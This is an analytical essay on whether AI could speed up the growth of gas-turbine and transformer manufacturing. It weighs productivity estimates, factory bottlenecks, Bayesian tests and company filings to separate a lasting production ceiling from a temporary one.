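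They guess that AI could double output by making workers more productive, triple it by improving how firms are run, and double it again as people who lose office jobs move into manual work. Together these gains multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. An economy growing 30% a year takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, so if the estimate is right, AI could support years of explosive growth before robots replace manual workers. But the gain happens only once, and each part of it looks smaller in an equipment factory than in the economy as a whole.

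The estimated doubling from better workers is based on studies of mostly manual jobs. In those studies, workers three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best one in 700, produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. AI would have to bring almost everyone up to that level, or push the best workers beyond it. The estimate could be too low, because it assumes performance follows a bell curve, and the very best workers may be better than a bell curve predicts.

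Advice helps coil winders and welders less than it helps people who follow written instructions, because winding and welding take more than knowing what to do. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a forum post about AI and productivity, argues that AI helps most when it knows much more about the task than the worker does. Novice customer-service agents gained a lot from AI, while experts gained nothing. So a factory full of novices could benefit more than one with experienced staff, which might make it easier to expand the workforce quickly.

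To estimate the gain from better-run firms, Davidson and Hadshar rely on three studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. They do not go beyond two standard deviations because AI would improve a firm's equipment more slowly than its planning. But the most productive firms probably have better workers as well as better managers, so the estimate partly double-counts the gain from better workers. It also applies poorly to turbines, because the three companies that dominate the market are presumably well-run already. Mitsubishi expects its improvements to raise output by 30%, whereas a tripling would raise it by 200%.

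The number of manual workers could plausibly double if AI takes over most office jobs. A turbine factory employs such a small share of the workforce that it could double its staff even today if it could train them. Power Magazine reports that GE Vernova started hiring and training about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 GW a year. New workers also need machines. They could use the existing ones at night if the factory runs only during the day, but a factory that already runs day and night would need more machines.

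The gains would not multiply fully even if no single machine limited output. Better workers and more workers both increase effective labour, but in most production, output rises less than proportionally when labour increases and equipment stays the same. In a standard model where labour receives 60% of income, four times as much effective labour raises output by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. If better management then tripled output, the total increase would be about sevenfold, compared with twelvefold if the gains multiplied fully.

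A bottleneck cuts the gain much further. If better management and labour could otherwise raise output by a factor of *m*, and the busiest machine already works for a share *u* of the available hours, output can rise at most by a factor of

$$M = \min\left(m, \frac{1}{u}\right)$$

Suppose a transformer factory's drying chamber is in use 70% of the time. Even if *m* is 10, output can rise only 1.4-fold. If the managers also cut each drying run by a fifth, the limit rises to about 1.8-fold. A foundry's presses or the hall where a transformer maker tests its units can limit output in the same way. A factory could avoid the limit by buying another chamber or building another test hall, but its growth would then depend on how quickly it could get them.

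*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer, argues that complex, low-volume equipment is expensive largely because of the skilled labour that goes into it. The post gives hospital MRI scanners as an example, and drying chambers and giant lathes probably fit the description too. If AI made skilled labour very cheap, this equipment could cost much less. A turbine maker would then take less risk by buying a lathe before it was sure of needing one. The lathe might not arrive any sooner, though, because its builder also needs large castings and time to machine them.

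Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of this problem. In a footnote, they say that a sixfold gain from better workers and better firms would probably not make robots multiply six times as fast, because factories are hard to build quickly.

### AI in equipment factories so far

Several turbine makers now use AI in their factories, but they mostly describe what the systems do and say little about how many more turbines they deliver as a result. Mitsubishi is introducing an AI scheduling platform in factories where up to a million parts can be in production at once. The company also uses image processing and sensors to automate skilled work. Power Magazine gives no measurements of the platform's effect on lead times or output.

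The Chinese turbine maker Shanghai Electric describes a blade production line in its press release *Shanghai Electric zavádí průmyslovou umělou inteligenci do výroby těžkých plynových turbín*, published by Metro.cz. AI vision lets robots pick unfinished blades out of a random pile with an accuracy above 99.99%, and the line can switch automatically between types of blade. Another system monitors rotor welding and returns inspection results within seconds. These are the company's own claims, and the accuracy figure covers picking up the blades, not how many finished ones the line produces.

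A small project by Mitsubishi and a partner, Algomatic, comes closer to AI-directed human labour. The companies analysed videos of expert and novice welders to capture skills that experts find hard to put into words. JCN Newswire (2026) reports that the project won second prize in a competition run by a Japanese government agency. The project deals with the kind of manual skill that advice alone may not improve, though the prize does not measure its effect on output.

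None of these accounts compares the time needed to design a transformer or turbine with and without AI, or gives a measured change in lead times or yearly output. The companies may have such figures and keep them private. Even a large improvement in one task might be hard to see in deliveries, because speeding up one step in a factory just moves parts sooner to the next queue. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that studies of AI usually cover narrow, well-defined tasks and often train the participants, so their results may not carry over to ordinary workplaces.

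Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company was seeking perhaps one or two more turbines from existing sites through productivity measures, robotics and AI together. That would be an increase of 1 to 2% on its fiscal 2026 capacity of about 115 large and medium-sized turbines. Its ordinary expansion had added capacity for about 30 turbines in a single year.

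## Observations that would decide between the two views

A gain of one or two turbines a year from AI and other improvements is about what either view would predict this early, so it hardly counts for or against a ceiling. An observation separates the two views only if it is much more likely on one than on the other. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

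$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid T)}$$

*C* is the ceiling view, *T* is the transient view and *E* is the observation. The odds of *C* against *T* after seeing *E* are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of *E* if *C* is right divided by its probability if *T* is right.

The backlogs themselves do little to decide between the two views, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose a jump in demand produces backlogs with probability 0.95 on the transient view and 0.99 on the ceiling view. Someone who gave each view a 50% chance would raise the ceiling view to 51% after seeing backlogs. Now suppose the probability that prices are still high in 2030 and output is growing by less than 15% a year is 0.2 on the transient view and 0.8 on the ceiling view. Seeing both would raise the same person's probability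 for the ceiling view from 50% to 80%. Someone who started at 20% would end at 50%.

Given the makers' plans, the 0.2 probability of a slow result under the transient view may be too low. GE Vernova plans growth of 11% a year to 2030, and Siemens Energy aims for average revenue growth of 12 to 14% a year over the same period, according to Reuters' *Siemens Energy erfreut Anleger mit Dividenden-Sprung* (2026). If cautious makers only carried out these plans, the result would be slow even if they could have grown much faster. Probabilities of a slow result of 0.7 under the transient view and 0.95 under the ceiling view might be fairer. Starting from even odds, a slow result would then raise the probability of the ceiling view only to 58%, while a fast result would raise that of the transient view to 86%. Output well above plan would therefore be more informative than output on plan, unless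 buyers had by then removed the makers' reasons for caution.

Several slow results are also weaker evidence if they share a cause. Two independent observations, each four times as likely under the ceiling view as under the other, would raise the probability of the ceiling view from 50% to 94%. But GE Vernova and Siemens Energy buy castings from the same few foundries. If their output always rose and fell together, the first company's figures would raise the probability to 80% and the second's would add nothing.

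### Seven tests

Public statistics on this equipment are poor, so RAND recommends more detailed trade data for turbines and transformers. Company accounts are more useful. GE Vernova (2026) reported its gas turbine orders and sales in gigawatts for each quarter in its July filing. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* quotes a Wood Mackenzie analyst who puts the average US delivery time for a gas turbine at six years.

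| Test | Transient view predicts | Ceiling view predicts | Latest reading | Series to follow | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth while prices stay high | 30% a year or more once makers trust demand | Under 15% a year | GE Vernova's turbine sales down 9% in the first half of 2026 | Gigawatts sold, in GE Vernova's filings; machines shipped, in ASML's results | Early 2029 for 2028, early 2031 for 2030 |
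| Queues after the factories due in 2027–29 open | Shorter, with deliveries up sharply | Hardly shorter unless orders fall | Six years for an American gas turbine | Wood Mackenzie's lead times, read beside deliveries | 2028–30 |
| Output when buyers carry the risk of overbuilding | Rises within about three years | Prices rise instead | Large advance payments, modest plant spending | Customer advances and plant spending in company accounts | 2029–30 |
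| Time to build and qualify a factory | Falls with practice | Stays the same or lengthens | About three years for a transformer plant | Announced and actual start dates; nobody seems to compile them | 2028–29 |
| Build delay at makers that use AI heavily | Much shorter than at others | About the same | No published comparison | Inventories relative to yearly costs, as a substitute | No date |
| Second doubling of output | Faster than the first | Slower | ASML's first doubling due around 2027 | ASML's yearly shipments | 2030–31 |
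| Growth after one shortage clears | Speeds up | The next shortage holds it at the same rate | Turbine blades and rotor forgings still scarce | Output beside the shortages that makers report | No date |

GE Vernova sold 7.5 GW of gas turbines in the first half of 2026, down from 8.2 GW a year earlier, while its orders rose from 12.2 to 20.1 GW. Half a year is too short a period to judge the transient view, although these figures seem to count against it. The number of turbines sold rose from 40 to 54 because the company delivered more small ones. Sales of its largest class fell from 13 to 8, and selling two or three more of those would have offset the fall in gigawatts.

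Yearly figures are less affected by chance. GE Vernova plans a rate of 20 GW in 2026 and 30 GW in 2030. Growth of 15% a year from the 2026 rate would bring it to 35 GW in 2030, and growth of 30% a year would bring it to 57 GW. Reaching 45 GW would count against the view that 15% is the limit, but it would not show that explosive growth is possible.

Data on grid equipment may decide between the two views sooner. GE Vernova's electrification revenue rose 29% in the first half of 2026, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, and the company attributed this mainly to higher volumes of switchgear, transformers and other substation equipment. If prices rose 8%, volume grew by about 19%, which is already above the 15% threshold.

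Turbine prices are harder to track. Bobby Noble of EPRI wrote in March that average prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to The Vanguard USA. In November, Reuters gave a range of $2,000 to $2,500 from the consultancy Aurora Energy Research. The two figures may cover different equipment, so following one source over time is safer than comparing them. Second-hand prices are a useful check because used turbines are available almost immediately, so their prices should fall soon after the shortage eases. Well-maintained used units sold for $1,500 to $1,700 per kilowatt in November.

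### Who pays if the factory stands idle

Output can be slow to grow because makers can't expand or because they choose not to. The best way to tell which is to see whether they expand when someone else would bear the loss from an unused factory. At present, the makers would still bear much of that loss. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports that turbine makers' shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said used less energy. Sam Reynolds, an analyst at the energy research institute IEEFA, told the magazine that he had seen little construction of new capacity. Siemens had instead announced round-the-clock shifts at existing plants.

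GE Vernova's *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026) reports that the company's contract liabilities, which are mostly customers' payments for work not yet done, rose by $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the company spent $0.8 billion on plant and software and $3.7 billion buying back its own shares. Plant spending more than doubled from a year earlier, though part of that increase came from the transformer maker it bought in February.

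Plant spending in the same accounts is an early indication of future output. After subtracting $348 million of depreciation, GE Vernova was adding to its plant at a rate of about $0.9 billion a year. That is 12% of the plant's $7.4 billion book value, close to the 11% a year by which the company plans to raise turbine output. Growth of 30% a year would require total plant spending of about $2.9 billion a year, $1.3 billion more than now. New plant costs more than the book value of old plant, but even at twice the price, the extra spending would be around $4 billion a year, only a little more than the company spent on its own shares in six months. These figures cover the whole company, including wind turbines, so they are only a rough guide to gas turbines. They still show that GE Vernova could afford much faster growth if it could get the machines, parts and people.

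An advance payment leaves the manufacturer with some risk, because it covers the turbines a customer has ordered but not the factory's later years. A better test would be a contract in which buyers pay for a new production line or promise to take its output for ten years. If manufacturers with such contracts expanded no faster than the others, caution could no longer explain the slow growth. If their output rose sharply, that would be direct evidence that the earlier limit was partly a choice. A manufacturer that signed such a contract now could begin production around 2029 if factories still take three years to build.

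### New factories and the next shortage

Part of those three years is a wait for equipment. Bruno Melles, who runs the transformer business at Hitachi Energy, told pv magazine (*Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026) that factory machinery can take two to four years to procure, especially the specialised systems for large power transformers. The article doesn't separate the machine builders' queue from the time they need to make each machine. If most of the wait is time in the queue, factory construction should speed up as machine builders expand.

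Construction time matters a lot for fast growth. An industry growing 30% a year must start building new capacity each year equal to 44% of its existing capacity if factories take two years to build, and 75% if they take four.

A new factory's opening date matters less than the dates when it makes its first approved delivery and reaches its planned output. Trench, the parts maker that GE Vernova has agreed to buy, has opened a plant in North Carolina, but the plant will start producing 765,000-volt equipment only in late 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Hitachi Energy's plant in South Boston, Virginia, is due to come online in 2028, pv magazine reports. The time needed to approve a new supplier depends on the maker, the supplier and the part, EPRI's experts told Power Magazine. They added that another forging supplier may not help much if it already serves the rest of the industry.

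The AI test requires the time from the start of work on a unit to its delivery, before and after a factory adopted AI, and nobody has published this. Company accounts provide a rough substitute. By Little's law, the value of a company's inventory divided by its yearly costs gives the average time that a dollar of material spends in the company. For GE Vernova in mid-2026 this was $12.7 billion divided by $32.6 billion, or a little under five months. Some unfinished equipment appears elsewhere in the accounts, so the true time is longer. The ratio also depends on what a company makes, and firms that adopt AI early may be better run anyway. A fairer test is whether the ratio falls more at heavy users of AI than at similar makers over the same years, though even a clear fall would not show that output had grown.

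The time makers take to double output a second time would test whether their early gains came from filling spare space and adding shifts, which they can do only once. Binder's model predicts that the second doubling will be faster than the first only under full automation, and today's makers might slow down for reasons that full automation would remove.

The choice of starting year can also reverse the result. Measured from 2025, ASML's yearly EUV shipments should double by 2027 or soon after. If they then rise 30% a year, the second doubling will take about 2.6 years, longer than the first. Measured from 2023, before sales fell, the first doubling takes almost five years and the second is faster. Anyone using this test should choose the starting year now, and 2023 seems better because the recovery from the fall then doesn't count as growth.

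When one shortage ends, the growth rate that follows is better evidence than whether another shortage appears. American aircraft makers ran short of machine tools, then aluminium, then labour, and their output kept rising fast. Turbine makers would fit this pattern if blades became plentiful and output growth rose from 11% to 25% a year before a shortage of forgings held it back. If growth stayed at 11% even with plentiful blades, that would strongly support the ceiling view. The next shortage could also be in a different industry. On Energy's *Bueller* (2026), a note by an analyst at the research firm Enverus, argues that chip supply limits how fast data centres can use the power that new turbines would provide.

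### Misleading signals

Queues can shrink without any increase in supply. A maker with 100 GW of orders and an output of 20 GW a year has a five-year backlog. The backlog falls to four years if output rises to 25 GW a year, but also if customers cancel 20 GW of orders. Only the first case is evidence against a ceiling, so anyone watching lead times also needs figures for orders, deliveries and cancellations. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February that gas-turbine lead times would start falling by 2027 as new capacity opened. That fall would support the transient view only if it came mostly from higher deliveries.

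Some demand could disappear quickly. pv magazine reports that firms are paying extra for transformer production slots before they have settled on a site. GE Vernova's official backlog excludes orders that customers can cancel without a substantial penalty, so it should be steadier than a figure that includes slot reservations. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy aims to convert reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average. A growing stock of reservations much older than that would suggest that the queue had been overstated.

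When a developer collapses, another customer may take over its equipment orders, so the collapse is weak evidence that the queue has shortened. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for Caterpillar gas generators with up to 1.7 GW of output, plus related construction services, according to Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026). OnePwr, a Texas company, had placed the orders two years earlier and apparently couldn't finance them.

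Local building bans are also ambiguous evidence, because they can change equipment orders without showing how fast factories can expand. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports halts on new data centres in some American regions where the grid and power plants are near their limits. A halt could reduce orders for grid transformers while pushing developers to buy turbines for their own sites or to build abroad.

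Politics can lengthen American queues without reducing what the world's factories can make. On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), that allows the Energy Department to block imports of transformers, high-voltage breakers, turbines and other equipment it judges a security risk. The department can also make owners replace equipment they already use, which would add to demand. Martin writes in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (2026) that the restrictions concern suppliers with ties to 24 countries, of which only China typically sells the power industry a wide range of equipment. The order is not a blanket ban (Fox Business, *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*, 2026), and the department has until 24 December to issue any rules it needs.

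A strict rule could therefore lengthen American waiting times while Chinese factories had open production slots. Comparing waiting times inside and outside the United States would show whether this was happening. Tariffs can have a similar effect, but they are unlikely to explain much of GE Vernova's turbine queue, because the company expects them to cost it only $100 to $200 million in 2026, less than half a percent of its revenue.

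Delivery figures can also overstate the increase in generating capacity. They may include turbines shipped without blades or rotors, which can't yet run. Makers can also produce more new turbines by doing less work on old ones. According to MarketBeat, Strazik said that new equipment could sometimes take priority over upgrades. In some cases EPRI is studying, upgrades can raise an existing turbine's output by a double-digit percentage, and many turbines from around 2000 now need major overhauls. If new turbines used up the blades needed for upgrades and overhauls, capacity would grow by less than sales of new units suggest.

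### Which results would carry over to automated industry

If output is still growing by only 12% a year in 2030, despite high prices and guaranteed buyers, that would be strong evidence of a limit on industry run by people. The limit would apply to full automation only if it came from physical processes, such as how long metal takes to cool or how fast a mine can produce ore, and not from labour, skill or caution.

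Many of the limits that manufacturers now describe come from a lack of skilled workers. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at BloombergNEF, told pv magazine that the need to train engineers in custom transformer design slows expansion. A workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed shortages of workers in precision casting, coatings and repair engineering. AI and robots that could do all of this work would remove these shortages, though making enough robots would take time. Fear of overbuilding should also weaken, as Binder argues.

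A company's step-by-step construction schedule for a new transformer factory would be better evidence about automated industry than the opening date alone, because it would show how much of the delay is physical work. Suppose a factory takes three years to start production, with one year of physical work and two years of hiring, approvals and queues. An automated industry that removed those two years would have to commit to new capacity only one year ahead. If all three years were physical work, automation would save no time unless it found a different process.

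Materials are the hardest part to classify. The Oak Ridge workshop flagged several specialised metals used in turbine alloys and coatings, including rhenium and hafnium. Miners get rhenium mainly as a by-product of copper and molybdenum, so turbine makers can't easily increase its supply by paying more. This could limit automated industry as well. But EPRI's experts told Power Magazine that raw material availability is generally not the problem, although costs are rising. Makers may also recycle more of these metals or design alloys that need less of them. A scarce metal would be good evidence of a lasting limit only if its output failed to rise at high prices and recycling and new alloys couldn't make up the shortfall.

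Approving equipment depends partly on physical tests. AI could read test results and write documents quickly, but the only direct way to learn how a blade behaves after 20,000 hours is to run one for that long, which takes more than two years. An automated industry could accept less testing, test many parts at once or rely on simulation, but this would raise the risk of failures across thousands of machines. Siemens Energy's wind-turbine losses show how expensive such failures can be.

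If turbine output grew 40% a year while people still ran the factories, that would show that a lack of physical capacity is not what limits turbine makers to 11% growth today. It would not show that the whole economy could grow that fast, just as the aircraft boom of the 1940s did not.

The most useful evidence would come from shared suppliers that already work around the clock, such as mills that make electrical steel and foundries that cast or forge turbine parts. Total steel output would be a poor measure, because electrical steel is a tiny part of it. The relevant figures are each supplier's tonnes delivered, its hours of operation and the time it needs to install another furnace or press. If several such suppliers had guaranteed customers and enough trained workers, but still could not grow by more than 10% a year because of the furnaces and presses themselves, an automated economy would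 probably face the same limit until someone found another way to make the parts.
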